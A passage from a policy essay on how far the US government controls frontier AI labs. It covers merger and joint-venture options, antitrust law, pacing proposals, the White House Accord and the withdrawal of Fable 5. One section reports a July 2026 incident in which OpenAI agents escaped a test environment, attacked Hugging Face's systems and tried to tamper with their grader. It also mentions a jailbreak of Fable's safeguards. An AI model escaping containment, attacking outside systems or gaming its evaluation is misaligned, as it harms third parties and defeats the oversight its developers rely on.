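| Outside projects | Allowed for government needs or the national interest | Members could not set up regional rivals | Last in the queue for chips | Need permission above a set size |

Neither AI proposal gives the cloud providers a vote. They would be suppliers and investors in a government project, which is quite different from the joint venture Aschenbrenner had in mind.

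### The Genesis Mission

The closest thing the United States now has to such a joint venture is the Genesis Mission. President Trump launched it by executive order in November 2025, and the Department of Energy runs it. It connects AI systems with the department's existing supercomputers and laboratories, and its goal is to double the productivity of American science and engineering within ten years.

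On 22 July 2026 the department announced the first 278 projects, chosen from more than 5,000 applications, according to the Chinese technology site Huxiu (2026). Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and non-profit organisations four. The projects cover subjects such as fusion, new materials and particle physics. Most get an initial phase of about nine months, and the director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory expects only around one in ten to go further. Some scientists worry that such a short deadline will favour quick demonstrations over basic research.

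So far only one project has second-phase money. Prometheus, which Idaho National Laboratory leads, will get $60 million over three years to design, build and run a nuclear reactor with the help of AI. Its industrial partners have promised more than $200 million towards the costs.

The federal government has committed more than $5 billion to the whole mission, and Huxiu puts the partners' pledges to the department at over $800 million. Microsoft offered $40 million in cloud credits and $20 million in engineering services, and IBM offered access to quantum computers worth $50 million. In a Townhall column, Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute gives a figure of $2.4 billion in computing from several leading AI developers. His total and Huxiu's may cover different companies or dates.

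Genesis has some features of a joint venture, since the state provides secure laboratories and the companies provide computing. The department chooses scientific projects that use AI, but it doesn't choose which frontier models the companies train, hold the models' weights or approve their release. The programme's $5 billion is also small, at less than 1% of what the largest cloud companies expect to invest in 2026 alone.

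Thayer wants the president to direct the mission towards curing cancer, and to get the labs to use at least 75% of their computing power to serve users. The 75% minimum would limit training, but it would come from a separate agreement with the labs.

### One possible venture

Nobody has published a charter for a venture in which all three parties have votes, so the one below is invented. It borrows from Comsat and Intelsat, and the amounts are illustrative.

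| Owner | Contribution | Shares | Board seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud providers | Data centres and chips worth $200 billion | 40% | 5 |
| Labs | Weights, methods and staff valued at $150 billion | 30% | 4 |
| Federal government | Sites, power and cash worth $100 billion | 20% | 3 |
| Public investors | $50 billion in cash | 10% | 3 |

The venture holds the weights on its own machines. A majority of the board can approve ordinary business, but a large training run or a model release needs approval from two-thirds of the directors who vote. If a release fails to reach two-thirds, the board can vote again after 60 days, and then a simple majority is enough. Directors with a private interest in a decision can't vote on it, and the three public directors decide who has such an interest.

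The government decides how the military uses its own copies, within the law. It can also veto a release for 90 days if a cabinet secretary gives written reasons to the board and to Congress. Only a federal court can extend the veto.

Suppose the venture trains a model that can break into well-defended networks, as OpenAI's did in the British tests. The labs add safeguards, and the board votes on whether to sell the model to the public. All five cloud directors, all three public directors and two of the lab directors vote for the sale. The three government directors and the other two lab directors vote against it. Ten votes out of 15 is exactly two-thirds, so the motion passes.

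Then a government director points out that one cloud provider has the contract to host the model. The public directors agree that this is a conflict of interest and exclude that provider's director. The vote is now nine out of 14 in favour, or 64%, and the motion fails. The government has stopped the release without using its veto, so it doesn't have to explain why.

On day 60 the board votes again, and nine to five is now enough to pass. The secretary has to issue a veto, with reasons, which lasts until day 150. If the model would have earned $4 billion a month, the five-month delay costs the owners $20 billion: $8 billion for the cloud providers, $6 billion for the labs, $4 billion for the government and $2 billion for the public investors.

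A loss of $4 billion wouldn't worry a government that wants over a trillion dollars for defence. Its intelligence agencies can also use the model throughout the delay, which gives them a reason to prolong it. The charter could forbid them to use it then, but the agencies would reply that they need a head start to find and fix weaknesses in software before anyone else gets the model. It might be better to let them use it and require them to report every weakness they find to the software's owner before the veto expires.

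The court is a weaker check than it looks. The D.C. Circuit deferred to Hegseth on a much less technical question, and a judge who sees classified evidence about a dangerous model would probably defer too. A vote in Congress would be harder to get than a court's approval, and more public.

The labs do worst in this dispute. After day 60, the two lab directors who think the model is unsafe can't stop the release, even if they are right. The labs also can't refuse a military use the way Anthropic did, because the venture has the weights. They can't count on the cloud providers to take their side either. The providers wanted a quick release here, but they could just as easily want a delay, as Amazon might have when it reportedly warned officials about Fable 5.

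### Would it be a protected monopoly?

Apart from any problem with antitrust law, critics could object that such a venture would let the biggest companies stop competing, with government approval. Levin similarly worried that Comsat might keep out competitors, treat outside users and suppliers unfairly, overcharge its customers or fall under the control of one company. Its owners might also hold back satellites to protect their investments in older technology.

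Some of this happened. Breslow remembered the board working to preserve Comsat's basic monopoly, and Intelsat had a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for more than a decade. AT&T never took over Comsat, but it had a competing interest in undersea cables, and the government had to press it to tell its European partners that it would choose satellites over cables where both were practical. Competition came from outside, as the FCC opened the domestic market in 1972, other countries built regional systems, and fibre-optic cables took much of the telephone traffic in the 1990s.

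Comsat had a stronger case for being a monopoly than an AI venture would. In 1960 the world had 543 intercontinental voice channels. Levin cites estimates that one satellite system could provide 7,800 by 1970, when even optimistic forecasts put demand at 4,650, so a second system looked like a waste of money. Frontier AI already has several competing labs with rapidly growing sales. A venture that absorbed the main ones would end competition that customers benefit from now, whereas Comsat's founders gave up competition that might have appeared later.

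Supporters of a single project mostly accept that it would be a monopoly and think this is an advantage. Forethought and Aschenbrenner both want at least a short monopoly to gain time for safety work. Under Forethought's proposal, the project's members would ban outside training runs above 10²⁷ calculations unless the project approved them. Belfield also hopes to reduce racing, but concedes that a single project would be more bureaucratic and might miss ideas that several competitors would have tried.

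A monopoly only helps with safety if its owners are willing to use the extra time it gives them. Cloud providers with 40% of the shares would want revenue from their data centres, and a government that joined in order to beat China might not want to wait either. Allowing anyone to train a rival model would protect customers, but the venture would then have to keep racing. Without rivals, customers would depend on a regulator to keep prices fair, and the only federal office that tests frontier models has no power over prices.

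Both problems would matter less if the monopoly were temporary. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) recommends an interim arrangement with a fixed end date, because the first project to build AGI might become so powerful that it governed the world in practice. Forethought's draft treaty would expire five years after AGI or in 2045, whichever came first.

Intelsat is an encouraging precedent but may not apply to an AI venture. The United States agreed to renegotiate Intelsat because everyone expected the American technological lead to shrink. If an AI venture's lead grew every year, its owners would have much less reason to give up control on the agreed date, and outsiders would have less power to make them.

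## Could the labs merge voluntarily?

The labs could merge without waiting for a state charter or public money. But each would lose its independence, antitrust authorities would have to clear the deal, and the leading lab would have to share its lead with its rivals. Aschenbrenner put "voluntarily" in quotation marks because he expected Washington to apply pressure. In autumn 2026 the leading labs asked for permission to slow down together, but none offered to merge.

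### Whose consent would a merger need?

An American merger normally needs the approval of both companies' boards and of shareholders with a majority of the votes. At the labs, unusually few people hold these voting and board powers. At Anthropic, the founders' company and a trust hold most of them. A non-profit foundation controls OpenAI, and the campaign group Not For Private Gain says state attorneys general oversee how it uses that control. For DeepMind to join a merger, Google would have to sell it or spin it off.

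OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, whose directors may weigh a stated public purpose against profit. A director who thought the race between labs was dangerous could therefore vote for a merger even if it wasn't the most profitable choice.

Outside investors would be harder to satisfy. Microsoft owns roughly 27% of OpenAI, has rights to its technology until 2032 and shares its revenue until 2030, according to the newsletter aicentral, in *The “Safety” Cartel*. Suppose OpenAI merged with Anthropic at the $1.4 trillion valuation that OpenAI was reportedly seeking in September, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. If Anthropic counted for its early-December value of about $2.2 trillion, Microsoft would own this much of the new company:

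27% × $1.4 trillion ÷ ($1.4 trillion + $2.2 trillion) ≈ 10.5%

Microsoft would keep a stake worth as much as before, but it would have less influence over the merged company, which would also depend on Amazon and Google for computing. Microsoft might also claim rights to whatever the two labs developed together, and would probably want a lot in return for giving them up.

### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

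OpenAI has promised to give way to a rival in some circumstances. In its Charter, which it first published in April 2018 according to Willison (2026), OpenAI warns that the last stage of AGI development could become a race without time for safety. It commits to "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI first. It would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

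OpenAI could keep this promise without merging. It could stop training rival models and lend the other project staff or computing capacity. The Charter names nobody to judge whether a rival is value-aligned or how close it is to AGI, so in practice OpenAI would decide when the promise applied. The promise also only covers a project that is ahead of OpenAI, and when several labs are close together, OpenAI can easily say that none of them is ahead.

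It is unclear whether the clause still applies. The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in August 2026, and Not For Private Gain says the commitment survived the company's restructuring. But the new principles OpenAI published in April 2026 leave it out, and Euronews (2026) took this to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside. The same month, Altman wrote that AGI has a "ring of power" that makes people do crazy things, and that the solution was "for no one to have the ring", whereas a merger would give it to a single lab. OpenAI has apparently never withdrawn the promise, but its rivals would be unwise to count on it.

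OpenAI's contract with Microsoft used to include an AGI clause, which would have ended Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI existed. Willison reports that the clause appeared to end in April 2026. If so, reaching AGI would no longer free OpenAI to take its technology into a merged project without Microsoft.

Even a lab that wants everyone to slow down has a reason to keep going. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that each lab may believe it is more careful than its competitors and so conclude that it should stay ahead. In 2023 tens of thousands of people signed an open letter asking every lab to pause for six months, but no lab did. A merger would end the race between the labs that joined, but the leading lab would gain the least from it.

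### What antitrust law says

The Clayton Act of 1914 forbids mergers that may substantially lessen competition. Companies planning a large merger must notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and then wait, usually for 30 days. The agencies can demand more documents, which often extends the review to many months. If they object, they can ask a court to block the deal.

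The agencies measure how concentrated a market is by squaring each company's percentage share and adding up the results. Under guidelines they issued in 2023, they presume a merger is illegal if the total ends up above 1,800 and the merger has raised it by more than 100. Suppose four labs had 30%, 30%, 25% and 15% of the market (these shares are invented). The two largest then merge:

Before: 30² + 30² + 25² + 15² = 2,650

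After: 60² + 25² + 15² = 4,450

The increase is 1,800, eighteen times the threshold. The labs could try to rebut the presumption, perhaps by arguing that customers have many other models available. Safety would be a weaker argument. Felstead cites a case in which engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by saying that price competition endangered the public. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act".

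The Sherman Act of 1890 covers agreements between companies that stay separate. Courts judge most such agreements under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. But they treat a few kinds as illegal *per se*, whatever the reasons for them. These include agreements between rivals to limit output, and a joint pause in AI development looks a lot like such an agreement. Felstead points out that the features that would make a pause work, such as firm commitments, verification and penalties for cheating, would also help a plaintiff prove that an illegal agreement existed. Companies that lose such cases can owe three times the damage they caused.

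The law is therefore arguably harsher on labs that agree to slow down together than on labs that merge. A merger would at least get an individual review. After it, training more slowly would be an internal decision, which the ban on agreements between competitors doesn't cover. This gives companies that mainly want more time for safety work an incentive to merge, even though a merger would end far more competition than a pause would.

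Congress could remove the antitrust risk by requiring every frontier lab to stop at certain danger thresholds, because a company that obeys a law isn't conspiring with its rivals. Democrats want to regulate AI when they take over Congress in January, but there is still no consensus on what a law should contain, according to CityNews' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

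### Voluntary agreements under the Defense Production Act

The president can already protect some cooperation between rivals under Section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which lets the government set up "voluntary agreements" among companies for national defence and gives participants a defence against antitrust suits. Mondaq's *Antitrust Exemptions For Competitor Collaborations In The Spotlight* explains the procedure. A government agency consults the industry at meetings that are normally public. The attorney general, after consulting the head of the FTC, must then find that the agreement is necessary for a defence objective and that nothing less restrictive could reasonably achieve it. The government ordinarily publishes the agreement, and the attorney general reports on its effects every year.

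The defence protects only companies that keep to the agreement's terms and don't deliberately break antitrust law. A later law, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, offers research joint ventures less protection. It guarantees that courts will judge them under the rule of reason and limits the damages they might owe, but it doesn't require the same government supervision.

The second Trump administration has used section 708 for nuclear fuel and, since June 2026, for munitions. Michael Cadenazzi, who runs industrial policy at the Pentagon, said the munitions agreement would let companies "communicate and work together, essentially collude" (Roque, 2026, *Pentagon aims to sidestep potential 'collusion' through Defense Production Act*). He had been working on it since around September 2025 (CBS News, *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*), so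 these agreements can take months to set up.

Labs could probably use such an agreement to share evidence of attempts to steal model weights. A joint limit on training is less certain, because the government would have to find that slower AI development served national defence. A merger is the least suited to such an agreement, because Section 708 protects particular actions under a supervised agreement, and no published court decision suggests that it would also protect a permanent change of ownership. The president would also have to start the process, and in September Trump called fears about AI "a hoax".

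### The dinner that shrank the defence industry

The Pentagon has brought about mergers before without ordering any. In autumn 1993 it invited about two dozen executives of defence contractors to a dinner that the industry called "the Last Supper". William Perry, the deputy defence secretary, then told them that the end of the Cold War would bring deep and lasting cuts to military spending and, by his later account, that they should adjust their plans. According to *The rise of the military-technology complex* in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, mergers over two decades reduced more than 75 firms to five: Lockheed Martin, RTX, General Dynamics, Boeing and Northrop Grumman. These five now receive about a third of the Pentagon's annual contract obligations.

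Perry didn't need to threaten these companies, because the Pentagon was the only important customer for many of their products and had told them it would no longer buy enough to support them all. It also let contractors charge some of the costs of merging to their government contracts if it expected to save money as a result.

The Pentagon later regretted some of the results. A review it published in 2022 found that since the 1990s the number of suppliers had fallen from 13 to three for tactical missiles and from eight to three for fixed-wing aircraft. When so few companies can bid, the Pentagon has less power to bargain over price and fewer alternatives if one of them fails. In 1998 the Justice Department sued to stop Lockheed Martin from buying Northrop Grumman, and the companies abandoned the deal, but most of the mergers had already happened. Shyam Sankar of Palantir also blames consolidation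 for the loss of innovation in the industry, though his company competes with the large contractors and benefits from that argument.

As a customer, Washington has much less power over AI labs than it had over defence contractors in 1993. According to the Bulletin, nine notable AI firms together had more than $5.8 billion earmarked for defence work in the last fiscal year. Anthropic took in nearly three times that in the quarter to September, while largely shut out of Pentagon work. The contractors were also facing a shrinking market, which made merging attractive, whereas the labs are growing quickly. To get the same result as Perry, an administration would have to use something the labs can't do without, such as chips, electricity or permission to release their models.

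### The labs ask to slow down together

The campaign for a slowdown began in July 2026, after the Hugging Face breach. About 1,200 OpenAI agents had escaped from a test environment, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face's systems, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and tried to tamper with the system grading them. Altman then said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

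On 28 July, employees of the frontier labs published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". The blogger thezvi counted 1,224 signatures and reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed it (*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). According to Fortune (2026), the letter said the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. The letter didn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

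Amodei went further on 12 September. He had become convinced that AI was speeding up its own development faster than safety work could follow, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents like OpenAI's might be able to take over much of the internet. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposes three steps:

1. Each lab gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for the others.
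2. Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

The second step creates the antitrust problem. Holland & Knight says the limits could cover computing power, the nature of training runs and the use of AI to improve AI. Amodei wrote in a footnote that some of this would need "government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions".

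Other lab leaders responded within hours. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that Altman agreed on the need for pacing and promised to let in outside evaluators, while Musk wrote only "Dario is right". Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (2026) reports that Hassabis endorsed a variation. In these responses, none of them accepted a particular limit on training.

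Amodei did not suggest combining the labs either. He argued that coordinated pacing would give them time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A merger would take away that advantage.

The labs then disagreed about whether they needed an exemption. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said on 15 September that the company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and saw no need for an exemption, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that by October AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. These positions may be compatible, since exchanging safety information is legally much easier than agreeing to develop AI more slowly.

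Antitrust officials were sceptical. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said he would be "deeply suspicious" of such requests and compared them to "moat digging". Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought existing law allowed safety cooperation, but offered to meet any lab with a concern. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* says he pointed to a 2014 policy statement that reassured companies about sharing technical information on cyber threats. That statement doesn't settle whether labs may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases.

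Critics on both left and right saw the plan as self-interested. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that the whole plan, including the regulation, would burden newcomers and benefit Anthropic. On 21 September, ABC15 Arizona's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported a suit alleging that the companies had already coordinated a slowdown that harmed their paying subscribers.

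The critics are right that a pact among the leading labs could protect them from competition, whatever their motives. Amodei partly agrees with the critics about the method, writing that regulation of all US frontier labs would be the most effective form of pacing. Regulation would also bind labs that refused to cooperate, and companies that profit from the decision about how slow to go would no longer make it. Regulation could still burden small firms if it applied to them.

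Congress has considered a much narrower antitrust exemption. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, proposed letting AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to steal data. According to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026), senators secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. The exemption Banks and Schiff proposed wouldn't cover a joint slowdown.

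### The White House Accord

On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI (now part of SpaceX) and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of safety controls:

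1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should prevent models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the staff and auditors, and oversees the fixes.

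The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord creates no legal duties, although Trump called it "morally binding". Basu reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility".

Members of Trump's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, met the signatories on 3 December to set dates. By 31 December 2026 each company must form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will put the controls in place. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim for their board committees to meet by then to review compliance, according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Since each company hires its own auditor and nobody can fine it for missing a date, the accord depends mostly on the companies' concern for their reputations.

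Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House meeting but didn't sign the accord, according to the Hindustan Times. Their companies are two of the largest cloud providers and major investors in the labs that signed. Their absence matters little for auditing models at OpenAI or Anthropic, but a merger would have to settle who supplied the computing and what happened to those investments.

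The accord also assumes that the labs will stay separate. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the accord's opening principle, that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". Each signatory keeps its weights and profits, and decides what to train and release.

### How far is this from a merger?

| Form of cooperation | What a lab gives up | Antitrust position | Position in December 2026 |
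|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing information about threats | Some secrecy | Probably lawful already | OpenAI has reported safety work with Anthropic and Google |
| Common safety standards | Some freedom over testing | Usually lawful if labs still decide separately | Six companies have agreed to meet |
| Joint limits on training | Sole control over when to train | May be illegal without a new law or government agreement | Amodei has proposed it |
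| Stopping to assist a rival | Its own frontier models | Depends on the terms | OpenAI has not invoked its Charter clause |
| Full merger | Its independence | Merger review, and probably a lawsuit | No lab has offered one |

A merger is still a long way off. The labs have agreed to discuss standards, and most of their leaders say they would accept a slower race if everyone slowed down. But a shared slowdown would leave each lab roughly where it is now, with its own investors and its own chance of winning, so a lab could support one for years without moving any closer to a merger.

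Financial trouble could bring about a merger sooner than concern for safety would. A lab with spending commitments as large as Anthropic's might need a buyer if its revenue stopped growing. Antitrust law is more lenient when a company is about to fail and has no other suitable buyer. But a failing lab would often have another buyer, such as a cloud provider with spare data centres and a weaker model of its own. The lab would then be more likely to become part of Amazon or Microsoft than of a single national project.

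## How much control does the US government already have without owning a lab?

No lab has merged with a rival or passed into state ownership. On 12 June 2026, the US government got Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models worldwide within a day, although no law clearly covered the case. The government's power is currently mostly over who may use a new model and when. It has much less say over what the labs train and no stake in their profits.

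### The soft nationalisation thesis

Unlike Aschenbrenner, whose essays had appeared two months earlier, Cheng and Katzke of the research group Convergence Analysis thought in August 2024 that a Manhattan Project for AI was unlikely. The industry already had more than $1 trillion in private funding and tens of thousands of people, and American policymakers tend to believe that private competition keeps the country ahead. Cheng and Katzke expected the government to tighten its control over privately owned labs step by step, and to nationalise them only as a last resort. They call this soft nationalisation, and describe it without recommending it.

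They list thirteen groups of policy levers, most of which run from mild to severe. To oversee a lab, the government might begin by asking for data on its customers and end by stationing officials there permanently, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does at power stations. It might first require labs to report large training runs, then require approval for each run, then require a licence, and finally ban some research. It could also buy a stake of 10–25% in a lab, take a "golden share" that carries a veto over major decisions, or buy the whole company.

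The thesis sets no fixed order for using the levers. Cheng and Katzke expect the government to respond to each shock with whatever combination seems strong enough to protect national security but still lawful and practical. In one of their invented scenarios, China and Saudi Arabia hire away hundreds of American researchers in 2027, and the government restricts where key researchers may work and travel. In another, China develops swarms of autonomous drones in 2029, and the government puts its own representatives on the labs' boards. The government doesn't buy a frontier lab in any of the scenarios. The only company it buys outright, in the scenario for 2035, is a biotech start-up whose AI makes lethal viruses easy to design.

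The thesis is hard to disprove because its list of levers includes even ordinary government contracts. One early reader objected that contracts and light oversight shouldn't count as nationalisation of any kind, and the reply accepted that the label doesn't suit many of the individual levers.

The Cairo Review sets out a more definite sequence. The government first wants to see what the labs are doing, through reports and tests. It then puts conditions on some training runs and releases. After that, labs do classified work, come to depend on defence contracts and get priority for chips and power. Washington would seriously consider ownership only if these steps failed, or after a crisis.

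### Thirty days of access before release

In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation test their models before release, as OpenAI and Anthropic already had. The centre had completed more than 40 assessments by then, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, but it still had no permanent legal standing.

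Press reports that month suggested that President Trump might make such reviews compulsory, but the executive order he signed on 2 June kept them voluntary. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) tells agencies to design a framework through which developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other "trusted partners". The developer and the government would choose these partners together. Officials could therefore have a model more than a month before the public does.

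The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models the framework covers, after classified tests of their cyber capabilities. Officials can share the results with developers when they think it appropriate.

The order also rules out using its framework to create a mandatory licence for AI models. Just Security argues that Trump couldn't lawfully have made approval compulsory, because that would need a basis in statute and the order doesn't invoke one. It also argues that courts would quickly have blocked the attempt.

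### How the government withdrew Fable 5

Anthropic released two versions of its newest model on 9 June, a week after the order. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners for defending computer networks. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had told the government the release date several times and that officials hadn't objected.

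On the evening of 11 June, Amazon told officials that its researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. At least five other companies called senior officials that night or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, spoke to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the government's response to Mythos.

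Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, supplies much of its computing and also competes with it. Amazon could gain or lose from the warning in several ways, so its motive is hard to guess. It said only that governments often ask for its advice on security risks.

Officials spent the morning of 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. At 1 p.m., according to a source at the company, they gave it 90 minutes to take down both models. The formal letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and barred all foreign nationals, including US residents and Anthropic employees, from using either model. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it had cut off everyone by about 10 p.m.

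The two sides disagree about how serious the problem was. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon's researchers got the model to identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Every other model Anthropic tested, including its much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and read the report at Anthropic's request, also thought the government's reaction was out of proportion.

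David Sacks defended the administration, claiming that officials acted "reluctantly" after Amodei "refused" to fix the problem or withdraw the model, according to Reuters. Someone familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been overconfident and had dismissed the finding as isolated. That may be a fair criticism of Anthropic's conduct that day, but the public technical evidence favours the company. If a much weaker model can do the same thing, withdrawing Fable did little to keep the ability from attackers.

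Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told Congress in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own assessment of the risk. S&P Global (2026) also reports that he admitted other agencies had not reviewed the order. He said they didn't need to, because the bureau had used an "is informed" letter. This kind of letter privately tells one company that it needs a licence to export something, and the State, Defense and Energy departments don't have to approve it.

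### Is using a chatbot an export?

The legal basis for the letter was weak, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* The Commerce Department cited a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, but applied it to all foreign nationals.

It also had to treat the use of a model as an export. Under the regulations, releasing technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. But a person who types a question into Fable receives only an answer, not the weights or the code. The bureau had earlier classified cloud computing as a service that these rules don't cover.

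The government's best reply would probably be *distillation*, in which a rival lab asks a model an enormous number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese labs of doing this. The essay counters that giving a finished piece of ordinary software to a foreigner in the United States doesn't count as an export under this rule, even though engineers can sometimes work out the source code from it with a lot of effort.

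Legion Legaltech, a legal technology company, sued over the order on 23 June. The government lifted the controls a week later, and Anthropic restored access on 1 July.

In return, Anthropic trained a new safety filter that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic promised officials earlier access to its models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power to help test them. Some of this continued existing work, but Anthropic made the promises in the same announcement in which it told customers the controls had ended.

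The same method might work less well next time. A lab that could verify its users' nationality could keep serving Americans, and the order would then be an ordinary export restriction. The lab would still have to keep its foreign researchers away from the model, which could slow its work considerably.

### A voluntary system with a threat behind it

On 25 June, while Fable was still offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the government had asked an American lab to restrict a model before its launch.

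OpenAI agreed, and around 20 companies got access the next day. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) says the government had approved these companies, while OpenAI's announcement says only that it had shared their names with the government. Altman publicly called the restricted release "bad news" because OpenAI had planned an open launch.

The restrictions ended on 8 July. A White House official denied that the administration had given any clearance and said that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies", according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026). Nine days later, S&P Global reported Kessler's warning that his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if labs didn't follow the voluntary route. The two officials' statements are hard to reconcile, and a lab deciding whether to refuse would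 probably pay more attention to Kessler, whose bureau had just shut down Fable.

The administration finished the framework in early August and kept it secret. Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that it covers only closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, and that it doesn't clearly define which capabilities or security risks trigger a review. During the 30 days, the model would be kept in a high-security environment, with limits on which employees could use it and detailed logs of who did. Officials asked for models as close to release as possible, which gives them a more realistic product to test but less time to influence how the lab builds it.

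*‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the White House had no plans to publish the framework. It was still secret in mid-October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). A company outside the meetings therefore can't know whether its next model is covered.

Critics from different political camps call the result de facto licensing. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that events have confirmed its author's early warning about the executive order. In the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Conner argues that the steps together created a licensing regime, though no single step did. He worries that a president could secretly give one political party early access to a powerful model before an election, or delay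 one lab while letting a rival proceed because the president's family had invested in it. He doesn't claim that either has happened.

An administration official told Axios in June that anything at Mythos's level or above would have to go through the administration, which is good evidence for the critics' case. But a lab that refuses can still go to court, and its legal arguments look good. Its case would be much weaker under a licensing law.

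Some critics would let the government keep this power. The Center for American Progress accepts that the executive branch may need to restrict a dangerous model temporarily, but wants Congress to require public disclosure and give courts a role. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* asks for a clear statutory process. Such a law would give the government more formal power than it has now, but labs would at least know the standard and how to appeal.

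President Trump announced an AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, according to the Washington Examiner. So far it has commissioned a report and set dates for the voluntary White House Accord. It could bring some order to a process that has involved the Treasury, the Commerce Department, the NSA and several White House offices. But a president can't give a task force legal powers that Congress hasn't granted to the executive branch, so the task force has no clear authority to make a lab wait for approval.

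### What the government controls now

| Decision right | What Washington can do in December 2026 | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Start training | Ask a lab to wait, or try to redirect its chips under the Defense Production Act | Courts have hardly tested the allocation power |
| Hold the weights | Ask for secure storage and access logs during a review | Voluntary, and for 30 days at most |
| Approve release | Ask for a delay, with export controls as the threat | Doubtful legal basis; the framework leaves out open models |
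| Set permitted uses | Insist on its own terms in government contracts, and exclude a lab that refuses | Doesn't change the terms for other customers |
| Take the profits | Negotiate for shares | Needs the lab's consent or a new law |

Cheng and Katzke were right that Washington would try several other means of control before ownership. So far, they have also been right that it wouldn't slow American AI development while China stayed outside any agreement, since Trump rejected the labs' proposals to pace that development.

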